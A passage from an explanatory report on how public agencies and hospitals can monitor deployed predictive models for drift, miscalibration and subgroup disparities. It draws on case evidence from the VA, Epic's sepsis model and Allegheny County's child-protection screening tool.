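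Even when the agency sets the threshold well, monitoring can flag a change in inputs that doesn't harm the system. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, lists this as the main drawback of methods that don't use ground truth. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* describes one hospital's charts, in which the share of patients admitted moved outside its normal range while the tool's performance stayed within its own.

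A system's performance can also drop without a detectable change in its data. If 300 fraudsters among 100,000 claimants switch from reporting irregular earnings to reporting steady ones, recall could fall from 80% to 50%, but the population stability index (PSI) would be only about 0.0001, too small for any test to pick up. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that agencies and hospitals should use separate statistical tests for changes in the data and drops in performance.

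The agency can also track the share of claims it flags, which needs no ground truth either. That share is normally 5.75%. When the system starts flagging 10% of honest claims, the share rises to 10.7%, which is hard to miss. When the fraudsters change their story, the share falls only to 5.45%. In a month with 2,000 claims, that means 109 flags instead of 115, which is well within ordinary variation.

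### Comparing outputs with the truth

To measure precision, the agency needs to investigate flagged claims and count the frauds. Suppose it reviews 50 a week, chosen at random from all the flagged claims. If officials instead start with the highest-scoring claims, as they sensibly might, they will measure precision only for those claims.

If precision falls from 14% to 10%, the number of frauds in a typical week drops from seven to five, and a stable system will often have a week with five. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the agency needs

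$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.14\times 0.86}+0.842\sqrt{0.10\times 0.90}}{0.14-0.10}\right)^2 \approx 424$$

reviews. The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. At 50 reviews a week this takes more than eight weeks, during which the system goes on flagging people. A fall to 7% would need only about 126 reviews, or two and a half weeks. Small deteriorations take longest to find, and an agency can shorten the wait only by reviewing more claims or by tolerating more false alarms.

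The eight-week figure also assumes that each review produces an answer at once. If an investigation takes six weeks, the agency learns of the fall after more than fourteen weeks. A claimant may then appeal, which may change the finding. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a precision alarm that worked when answers were instant but never went off when they came as late as they do in mental health care.

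One remedy is to track an earlier outcome that tends to move with the real one. Feng and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether patients will survive 30 days, which a hospital could check against survival at five days. The benefits agency could count how often a first phone call reveals a discrepancy. The calls will give the wrong answer for some claimants, and *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) warns that an agency relying on substitute answers has to check those answers too. But the count can still work as an early warning as long as it changes when the real figure does.

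### Control charts

The calculation above suits a single test on a batch of reviews. An agency that checks new results every week needs a control chart, a tool from factory quality control that plots a measure over time with limits for its normal range. The chart helps the agency distinguish ordinary variation, which it should ignore, from variation with a particular cause.

The simplest version, the Shewhart chart, compares each week's count separately with limits usually set three standard deviations from the average. It catches sudden, large failures well, but it would be useless here. With 50 reviews and an average of seven frauds a week, the lower limit is below zero, so even a week with no frauds would not trigger an alarm.

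A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small shortfalls instead. The agency expects seven frauds a week and wants to know if the average has dropped to five. It takes the midpoint, six, and each week adds six minus the number of frauds found. The total never goes below zero, so good weeks don't build up credit that could later hide bad ones. In this invented run, precision falls to 10% in week 4:

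| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds found in 50 reviews | 7 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

If the agency raises the alarm when the total reaches 8, it will act in week 9, although no single week looked alarming. At that limit, a healthy system would produce a false alarm about once every two years, and a fall to 10% would take about eight weeks to detect on average. The chart is no faster than the single test, because both use the same 50 reviews a week. Its advantage is that the agency doesn't have to know when to start counting, and a worse failure triggers the alarm sooner. If the reviews suddenly found no fraud at all, the total would pass 8 in the second week.

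### Checking calibration

Precision can stay the same while the individual scores become inaccurate. Suppose an agency reviews 424 flagged claims, of which 300 displayed a fraud risk of 10% and 124 a risk of 24%. If the scores were accurate, it would find about 30 frauds in each group, but it finds 45 in the first and 15 in the second. Precision is still 14% (60 of 424), but the claims with the higher displayed risk are now slightly less likely to be fraudulent (12% versus 15%), so officials who investigate the highest scores first are starting with the wrong group.

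A calibration check compares the risks a system displays with the frequencies observed. The gap can be large even in a model that sorts cases well. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, tested an image classifier that distinguished vehicles from animals and fitted a curve relating its confidence to how often it was right. According to their curve, when the classifier was 99% confident that a picture showed a vehicle, the real probability was about 66%.

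A fitted curve of this kind also lets an agency correct the scores. Franck and colleagues then use a CUSUM chart to detect when the corrected scores stop matching outcomes. For each case, the chart compares how well the outcome fits the corrected score with how well it fits a version distorted in a specified way, and adds up the evidence for distortion. The chart uses only predictions and outcomes, so an agency could run it even if the supplier won't reveal the model.

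### Fraud among claims that nobody checks

So far the agency has learned only about flagged claims. To estimate recall, it also needs to check a random sample of unflagged ones. A check of 1,000 would find about two frauds, with a 12% chance of finding none. If recall fell from 80% to 50%, the same check would find about five. An agency that raised the alarm at five or more would miss this drop about 39% of the time. If each check takes two hours, 1,000 of them would also take one official roughly a year and put about 998 honest households through an inquiry.

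The underlying problem, which researchers call selective labels, is that an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that a court learns whether a defendant would have failed to appear only if it releases that defendant. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) says that child protection agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the cases they chose to investigate. A missed case can look the same as a correct decision to leave a family alone. If an agency retrains its model on the cases it investigated, the new model will have the least data on the kinds of case that the old one overlooked.

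*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes a partial solution used by the US tax agency, the IRS, which runs two kinds of audit. Operational audits target returns on which more tax is probably owed. National Research Program audits examine a random sample drawn from different classes of taxpayer. The IRS uses these random audits to estimate total unpaid tax and to find new kinds of non-compliance.

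A benefits agency could likewise sample more heavily where it expects to find missed fraud. If 100 of its 200 missed frauds were among the 5,000 claims that scored just below the cutoff, checking 1,000 of those claims at random would find about 20. The agency would still need to check some other claims, since a new type of fraud may well get a low score.

Random checks also work much better where errors are common. Försäkringskassan (2023), Sweden's social insurance agency, estimated that 13.8% of its 2021 spending on a benefit for parents of sick children was paid incorrectly. That figure is a share of spending and covers all errors, not just fraud, so it isn't comparable with the invented 1% fraud rate. But an agency with that much error would not need thousands of checks to learn something.

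Even a careful investigation can miss things. IRS statisticians adjust the results of their research audits to account for under-reporting that examiners missed. GAO reported in 2024 that this adjustment raises the estimate of tax lost to individual under-reporting from $145 billion to $278 billion, and criticised the IRS for not studying why the gap is so large. Some of the gap may come from the statistical technique, but if the estimate is roughly right, examiners miss almost half of the under-reporting. An agency that treats its reviewers' findings as ground truth will underestimate its system's precision. It will also overestimate the system's recall if reviewers miss a larger share of the fraud among unflagged claims than among flagged ones.

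### Breaking the results down by group

A system can perform well on average but badly for one group, so agencies need to repeat these measurements by sex, age and ethnicity, and for combinations of these. The samples quickly become too small. If a minority makes up 5% of both claimants and flags, two or three of the 50 weekly reviews will concern its members. Collecting 424 reviews for that group would take more than three years.

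Some groups are too small for any result to show convincingly that a system does worse for them. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how large a disparity must be before a test can confirm it in a group of a given size. In the benefits example, suppose 14% of flags are correct overall, but every reviewed flag in one group is wrong. The group needs at least 20 reviewed flags before this counts as evidence, at the 5% level, that the system does worse for them.

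An agency can easily mistake such a result for proof that the system is fair. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, list three possible reasons for a test finding no disparity: there is none, the test looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small. The printed output is the same in each case. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends recording small groups as unresolved. The agency can then collect more data or pool similar groups, though pooling may hide the difference it is looking for. If it suspects harm, it can also examine how the system reaches its decisions, including which inputs it uses and whether these stand in for ethnicity or sex. For the smallest groups, this examination is probably the only source of evidence that will come in time.

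In larger groups, statistics can be enough to detect a failing system. In 2018, the Swedish inspectorate ISF examined the model that Försäkringskassan used to select parents for fraud checks and concluded that it "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment", according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*. The agency rejected the conclusion and questioned the analysis. It stopped using the model only during a later investigation by the data protection authority, which Computer Weekly covered in November 2025.

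### Setting the alarms

An agency that monitors several inputs, performance measures and groups soon has forty figures to watch. If it tests each figure weekly, with a 1% risk of a false alarm per test, it will get about 21 false alarms a year from a system that is working properly (40 × 52 × 0.01). If the figures vary independently, about one week in three will have at least one false alarm. If each takes a day to investigate, staff will lose about a month of working days a year and eventually stop investigating. This alarm fatigue can leave an agency worse off than having fewer measures that people take seriously.

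Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. Ba simulated 20 inputs, five of which had drifted. Testing each at the 5% level found nearly all the drifted inputs, but 26% of the alarms were false. The traditional correction, which divides the 5% by 20, removed almost all the false alarms but found only 61% of the drifted inputs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found 91% of them, and only 5% of its alarms were false. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and applies a less strict standard further down the list, so several strong signals make it easier for a moderate one to count. With a 5% setting, the agency with forty measures would have a false alarm in two or three weeks of the year.

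Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that testing a stable model every day at the 5% level will almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year. He proposes a chart with at most a 5% risk of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. The chart works like a gambler who starts with one coin and keeps betting that new results will differ from old ones. While the model is stable, the gambler cannot expect to gain and has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding 20 coins, the point at which the chart raises the alarm. This would suit an agency for which each false alarm is expensive, but the chart can be slow to detect a change that affects only some kinds of case.

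An agency can't simply copy its alarm limits from elsewhere. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, found that CUSUM results for hospitals depend strongly on how many cases a hospital treats and how often things normally go wrong. If a national agency gives all its offices the same limit, large and small offices will therefore have different false-alarm rates.

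### Finding the cause

An alarm means only that something has probably changed. Feng and colleagues recommend using a fishbone diagram to sort possible causes into changes in the inputs, in how common the outcome is, and in how the inputs relate to the outcome. An agency can sensibly start with the causes that are quickest to check, such as a broken link or a software update, and then ask whether a law or an office procedure has changed. Agencies usually know about new rules in advance, so they should tell whoever runs the monitoring.

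The pattern of alarms also helps to narrow down the cause, because each method detects some faults and misses others:

| Fault | Inputs and flag rate | Reviews of flagged claims | Random checks of unflagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to half the employers breaks | Clear signal within days | Perhaps none, if true and false flags fall together | More missed fraud, but slow to show |
| More honest claimants do casual work | Clear signal; flags nearly double | Clear signal; precision falls to 7% | None |
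| Fraudsters report steady earnings | None | Precision falls to 9%; about six weeks to detect | More missed fraud, if the sample is large |
| New law changes what counts as fraud | None, if claimants behave as before | Signal once reviewers apply the law | Signal once reviewers apply the law |
| System predicts the wrong thing | None | None, if reviewers use the same definition | None, if reviewers use the same definition |

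The most troubling fault is predicting the wrong thing, because all of a system's performance figures can still look excellent. Roy and colleagues describe the best-known case, a widely used American healthcare algorithm that was supposed to find patients who needed extra care but instead predicted their health costs. It gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients, and this disparity was not visible in its overall performance figures.

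A benefits agency could make the same mistake by training its model on recorded overpayments and calling them fraud. Many overpayments are honest errors, so the model would learn to flag people who struggle with forms. Reviewers who then ticked "overpayment found" would make the model look accurate. Drift measures and control charts cannot show whether the recorded outcome is the one the agency cares about, so a person has to check.

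A fault that was present from the beginning is almost as hard to detect. Drift measures and Farran's chart both compare the system with its own past, and the chart does not flag poor calibration that stays equally poor. An agency therefore has to compare its figures with a fixed standard as well as with last year's. It also has to allow for outcomes that officials changed by acting on a prediction.

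### What gets in the way

A competent statistician could set up most of this mathematics in a few weeks. Participants in NIST's 2025 workshops, including 33 federal staff at the session for agencies, mostly described obstacles other than the mathematics. Rao and colleagues report that monitoring is expensive, particularly when people have to check the outputs, and that organisations struggle to hire or train staff who can do it. One participant warned that a lack of experts can lead to "blind spots and overconfidence".

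Privacy also makes monitoring harder, because logs detailed enough to explain a failure contain personal information. An agency that doesn't record ethnicity can't directly check whether its errors affect one ethnic group more than others. Records may also be scattered across several computer systems, making it hard to connect a score with the decision that followed.

Participants also said that they lacked agreed methods and standards. They were unsure what to measure, what baseline to use, how far a figure could move before someone should act, and what to do then. Agencies find it hard to share tools because the measures depend so much on how each system is used. Rao and colleagues worked from notes of what people said, so they can't tell which obstacle matters most.

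Monitoring is not much more developed in health care, despite the field's long history of statistical quality control. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found plans for monitoring after launch in only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. They describe existing monitoring as often "manual, sporadic, and reactive".

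## How well do these methods work on real systems?

Hospitals supply most of the evidence because they record what happened to nearly every patient, often within days or weeks. Researchers can run a model on years of those records and measure how its performance declines. Most of the studies below did this, so they provide stronger evidence that models go wrong than that anyone notices in time. In the one clear case where staff stopped a system that was in use, nurses had complained about it.

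### Predicted risks that became too high

Davis, Lasko and colleagues started much of this work at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). For *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), they built seven models that predict sudden kidney damage in hospital, using admissions from 2003, and tested them on the next nine years of admissions. All seven kept ranking patients about as well as before. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues put their AUROC at around 0.75 throughout. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

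The predicted risks, however, became too high as kidney injuries fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions and the models kept predicting closer to the old rate. The error grew steadily in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and neural network models. An agency that tracked only AUROC would have missed the error in all of them.

EuroSCORE, which estimates a heart surgery patient's risk of dying in hospital, developed a much larger error. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, the prediction had risen to 7.6% and the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. Anyone who judged hospitals by comparing their deaths with the prediction would then have concluded that an average hospital was preventing 63% of the expected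 deaths.

Regular retraining helps, though the gain can be modest. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* replayed several years of children's emergency visits. Predicted and observed admission rates typically differed by 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 points with none.

### Repairs that did not help everyone equally

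In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) later tested a drift detector and a repair procedure together, again on VA records. From a set of 1.74 million surgical cases, they used those from 2013 to train three models to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then ran the detector through the next ten years of records in order, as if the models had been live. When calibration worsened, the detector raised an alarm and the repair procedure chose a correction.

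This led to two recalibrations of the death model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. Four of the twelve came in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted surgery and its outcomes. The corrections kept the death and pneumonia models well calibrated but did not restore their accuracy. They restored the readmission model's accuracy, but its recall ended up lower than when it was new.

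The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but more so for Black patients. The detector missed this difference because it pooled all patients. Recalibration improved the results for both groups but did not close the gap in accuracy. Running the same calibration check separately by race would probably have missed the gap too, because the difference in calibration between the groups stayed fairly stable. To find it, an agency would have had to decide beforehand to compare accuracy, or the rate of false alarms, by race.

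Updating brought the accuracy gap between men and women back to near its original size in the readmission model, narrowed it somewhat in the death model and made no difference to it in the pneumonia model. Davis and colleagues call the work exploratory, and they tested many measures without adjusting for the number of tests. The individual gaps are therefore less certain than the general finding that a repair that improves a model overall can still leave it less accurate for one group.

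### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a US company that sells hospital record systems, released a model to predict it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In June 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in the university's own hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.63. It flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis (a recall of 33%), and about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its precision). Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged patients, or one in 38, had sepsis that doctors had not treated promptly.

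Epic had reported better results for its sepsis prediction tool, partly because it identified sepsis from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but called its definition of sepsis imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Monitoring the tool against the same codes could have kept producing good figures indefinitely.

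The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis and prescribed them could change the score. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers gave it only data from before any treatment or test. This fault is hard to catch with ordinary performance figures, because a model that relies on doctors' existing suspicions will often be right.

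Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in August 2022. It had begun work in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, so the study's publication could not have prompted the revision. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that the new version adopts the international consensus definition of sepsis. The new version also uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients.

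The best test of the revision is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It covers 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had just switched to the new version. The old version kept running in the background, so both scored the same patients in real time. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When each site's cutoff was set to catch 60% of the eligible sepsis cases, the new version's precision was 13–26%, compared with 7–14% for the old one.

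| New version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of eligible cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The third row shows why a hospital can't use another's settings. If Michigan used Emory's cutoff of 37 instead of 14, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and possibly far fewer. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. When they are included, as in the last row, the share of cases caught at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%. The model missed these early cases, though doctors may well have spotted many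 of them without help.

Even this careful test used an imperfect definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so they missed untreated sepsis. An alert could also have prompted those orders, which would make the alert look correct. Recorded sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the switch, so a large effect from such prompting is less likely. The study did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

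Researchers disagree about what was wrong with the original model. Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, blames incomplete and badly coded hospital records, not the model's inference. Wong and colleagues blame the use of antibiotics as an input, the definition of sepsis and poor transfer between hospitals. Their comparison of the original and new versions favours their explanation, because both versions used the same hospitals' records and the new one did better at every site. However, local tuning may have helped the new version cope with untidy data.

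The fault persisted long after researchers had documented it. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version, while 95 were using the new one.

### Alerts that nurses stopped

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the original model's alerts because nurses reported getting too many. Davis, Dorn and colleagues put the increase in alerts at 43%. This is the only problem in these studies that staff demonstrably caught in live use, and it may not have been a fault in the model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) gives two possible explanations. The model may have become less accurate because the mix of patients had changed, or the alerts may have been accurate but more than an overstretched hospital could handle, given that over a quarter of patients hospitalised in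 the first wave died or needed intensive care.

A daily count of alerts would have shown the rise under either explanation. To tell which was right, the hospital would have had to compare the alerts with patients' outcomes. The nurses' complaint was still a good reason to pause, since alerts that staff have no time to answer don't help patients.

### Drift detectors on X-rays and ward records

The pandemic also let researchers test automatic detectors on a real change. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital group in Ontario and a model that looks for 14 conditions. Their detector compared new images and model outputs with older ones, without needing diagnoses. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the model's average AUROC hardly changed.

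Kore and colleagues take this as a reason to monitor inputs as well as performance. A new lung disease is a good reason to recheck a chest X-ray model, although a sceptic could call this case a false alarm because the measured performance was fine. An average over 14 conditions can easily hide a problem with one of them. In a related test, the averages moved by less than 3% while the scores for individual conditions moved more.

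The researchers then created changes of known size. With 4,000 images in each period, the detector picked up a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it picked up an increase in patients over 65 only when the increase reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. For male patients, the detector gave a significant result with 4,000 images once the increase reached 40%, but with 500 images it never gave one. A large hospital group might take 4,000 X-rays in days, while a small one might need months.

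Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, ran a similar test on a model that predicts death within two weeks. They also simulated live use on old records, in this case from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They found no shift when they compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier years, but they did find one in April 2020 when they used a moving 14-day window.

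At one hospital, the detector also picked up changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests. These changes lowered AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. An upgrade to a third test at two other hospitals set off no alarm. The detector could find some harmful changes before anyone knew the patients' outcomes, which public bodies need when outcomes take a long time to learn. But the researchers did not compare its alarms with a complete list of harmful and harmless changes, so its overall detection rate is unknown.

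Subasri and colleagues also report that, during the pandemic, retraining the model after each alarm raised its AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving it unchanged. That figure is hard to believe. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or below, close to chance, during a period when the overall comparison found no shift. The researchers also seem to have chosen the retraining schedule using the same 18 months of data that they used to measure the gain. Retraining may well have helped, but probably by much less.

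Some other tests give the detector an easier task. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulates two months of scans at 100 a day and checks whether control charts detect, for example, a switch from adults' chest X-rays to children's, which a radiographer would notice without a chart. It is harder to tell which of the subtler changes matter, a question Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) raise in the title of their work on chest X-rays, *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* None of the tests on hospital records described here gives a detection rate, a typical delay and a false-alarm rate together for the same detector in live use, so an agency still has to rely mostly on simulations such as Ba's for those figures.

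### Reports of harm from medical devices

The United States also has a national system for catching faulty medical devices. Manufacturers must report harmful events to a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database called MAUDE, and patients and clinicians can report them voluntarily. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines how well MAUDE captures the problems particular to devices that use AI, and reports that the FDA had authorised 950 of these devices by August 2024.

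The database's categories are one obstacle because they do not distinguish a program that crashes from a model that has drifted. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matched reports with AI devices by manufacturer and device name, then sorted the problems into 27 broad types. A single type covers all software, including both ordinary programs and AI systems. The analysis recorded whether each type of problem had ever come up for a device, which helps find patterns but does not measure how often the device fails.

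MAUDE couldn't supply that rate anyway. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* explains that its reports are incomplete and sometimes inaccurate, and that under-reporting makes it impossible to work out how common any type of event is. Staff may not know how to report, or may work where reporting is uncommon. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* notes that they may also fail to connect the harm with the device.

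That last reason is probably the most serious for AI. Someone can inspect an infusion pump that delivers the wrong dose, but if a model gives a sick patient a low score and a doctor sends the patient home, the result looks like bad luck or a doctor's mistake. A gradual loss of calibration, like the one in the VA's kidney models, may produce no single event to report. Recalls also depend on somebody identifying a fault first. An AI device with no reports and no recalls may therefore be working well, or nobody may have checked it.

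### What carries over to welfare, tax and policing

Hospitals are unusually good places to monitor a model. They learn whether a patient died or was readmitted within 30 days regardless of the risk the model predicted, and patients don't try to manipulate the prediction. Benefits agencies have neither advantage, and police mostly record the offences that they look for or that people report. Monitoring will therefore probably detect a smaller share of model problems in these agencies than in hospitals.

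Sepsis is the closest medical parallel to welfare or policing, because the record of who had it depends partly on what staff decided to do. Even researchers at well-equipped university hospitals disagreed with the developer about how to define the outcome. A benefits agency has the same trouble telling fraud from honest error, and usually fewer independent researchers examine its data.

The kinds of failure carry over between systems better than the detection rates do. Suppose fraud at the invented benefits agency fell from 1% of claims to about 0.8%, the same proportional drop as in kidney injury at the VA. Even if the system's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, its precision would drop from 13.9% to 11.5%. The agency would need about 1,200 reviews to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, which would take 24 weeks at 50 reviews a week. A hospital that records every patient's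 outcome could detect a similar change much sooner.

A model's performance can vary widely between sites, which should worry any national agency with local offices. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published tests of Epic's first sepsis model found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The performance of a benefits or policing tool could vary as much between regions, and a single national figure would not show it.

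### Failures caught and failures missed

None of these studies measures what share of all failures monitoring caught. Researchers who introduce a change themselves know exactly what there was to find, but real faults may be subtler or of a different kind. Researchers who replay old records can show that a model got worse, but not whether staff using such a model would have noticed. MAUDE records only the faults that somebody noticed.

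Santoro calls a related gap the "denominator problem": hardly anyone compares the harm AI has done with the number of times it could have done so. The total number of faults is even harder to establish, because someone has to look for them in systems that appear to be working. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model, but researchers published tests from only some of them. It is unknown how many of the others had already found the problem through their own checks.

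## Do the officials who use a system catch its errors?

The Michigan nurses objected to the number of alerts. A single wrong score is harder to notice, because it looks just like a right one. The best evidence on whether officials notice wrong scores comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault distorted some risk scores for up to two and a half years. Call workers made up for many of the errors in individual cases, but they did not know there was a fault, and the tool kept producing wrong scores.

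### A fault in the hotline's scores

State law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those of bodily injury. For less severe allegations, including many of neglect, hotline staff choose whether to investigate ("screen in") or close the report ("screen out"). In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide.

For each child, the first version of the tool used past records to estimate the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years and the risk that somebody would report the family again in that time. It converted each risk to a score from 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest score for any child on the report. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in", though a worker could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

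The software wrongly got zero from some live database queries during calls, so a parent with several earlier reports could appear to have none. Most of the errors made the score too low. The county later reran the model with corrected inputs, which let researchers compare the score a worker saw for each report with the correct one. Even a correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to a child's safety, so the recalculated score is not ground truth.

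De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the two scores with workers' decisions on 11,802 reports. Workers did not simply follow the displayed score, since they treated reports with similar displayed scores differently depending on whether the score was right. Among reports that displayed a score of 11 to 15, they screened in for investigation almost 60% of those whose score was too low, against about 30% of the rest.

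These extra investigations seem to have been justified. After a visit, a social worker decides whether the family needs services. In the same 11-to-15 band, more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the others. The social workers never see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly. Acceptance is still an official's judgement, and impact evaluations are needed to show whether children ended up safer. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) mentions one such evaluation, a randomised trial.

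### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Workers screened in 66% of all reports marked mandatory, and 57% of those that the fault had wrongly marked mandatory. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as a sign that workers were more willing to override a mistaken mark. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a fuller analysis, found only 41 wrongly marked reports. If the 57% comes from a similar number, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 72%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

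The fuller analysis also found that workers screened in reports that had been wrongly marked more often than similar unmarked ones. This may be a sign of automation bias, but the difference did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Workers have to persuade a supervisor if they want to close a marked report, so some of the difference may come from that extra effort rather than trust in the tool.

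The result held for reports whose scores were too low. Their odds of being screened in were about 70% higher than those of correctly scored reports with the same recalculated score, and the odds that an investigated family was accepted for services were nearly three times as high. This result is surprisingly good, because workers who had only corrected for the error would be expected to treat the two groups alike.

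The likely explanation is that the fault was not random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from the facts of a case, so the affected families may have been in more obvious trouble than their recalculated scores indicated. Neither the researchers nor the county could reproduce the fault, so they could not calculate the wrong scores for reports from before the launch and check whether workers who had never seen a score treated those families the same way.

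A worker who never looked at the score would also have passed this test. Some workers clearly did use the tool, because the screen-in rate for reports with the highest recalculated risk rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. But they did not all rely on it, and a wrong score is easier to resist if you give it little weight. In a survey reported in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), 11% of call screeners always used the score to inform their recommendations and another 28% almost always did.

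Most of the errors were also small. Only about one report in ten had a score that was off by more than five points, so workers usually saw a score close to the correct one. The Allegheny results therefore support the fairly narrow conclusion that experienced staff with other information can avoid missing serious cases when a tool understates the risk. They are much weaker evidence that staff can catch false alarms, which are the main danger in fraud detection.

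### Why the fault lasted so long

The date of the discovery is unclear. De-Arteaga and colleagues put it "some time after" the launch. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the miscalculations continued until February 2019. If the 2019 date is right, the fault continued after the county replaced the first version of the model in November 2018.

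The county's account, published two months after the repair, describes problems that match this fault, though it does not name it. For some of the tool's variables, the software searched the tables where data are stored after a case has been processed. During a call, the data were still in temporary tables, so the software would have found nothing. Before the launch, researchers had checked that the live system gave the same scores as their own copy of the model, but they used historical records. Those records were already in the final tables, so the check could hardly have revealed the problem.

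The false zeros may have been there from the beginning, so the county needed to compare live inputs with the data the researchers had used to build the model, not just with earlier months. It concluded that its original quality checks were "not sufficient to properly monitor" the tool, and that it should have had automatic alerts for unusual data instead of relying on analysts to find changes by hand. In April 2019 it was still developing those alerts.

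About two years before the repair, call screeners had already noticed that some scores looked wrong. In surveys for Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), carried out within seven months of the launch, 72% of screeners reported that they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% reported seeing such scores more often. They told a supervisor, contacted technical staff or relied on other data.

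Cheng and Chouldechova state that the workers were not aware of the miscalculation, and some of their complaints may have had other causes. A score can look wrong because the model weighs a family's history differently from the worker, and the tool had other bugs in its first months, including missing and duplicate identity numbers. The county had many vague complaints, some probably caused by a real fault, and no quick way to sort them.

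Workers' good judgement may even have helped to hide the problem. When a worker saw a wrong score of 8, read the file and sent an investigator anyway, the family got a visit and there was no bad outcome to explain. The worker's decision protected that family but did not fix the system, so the next worker saw the same kind of wrong score.

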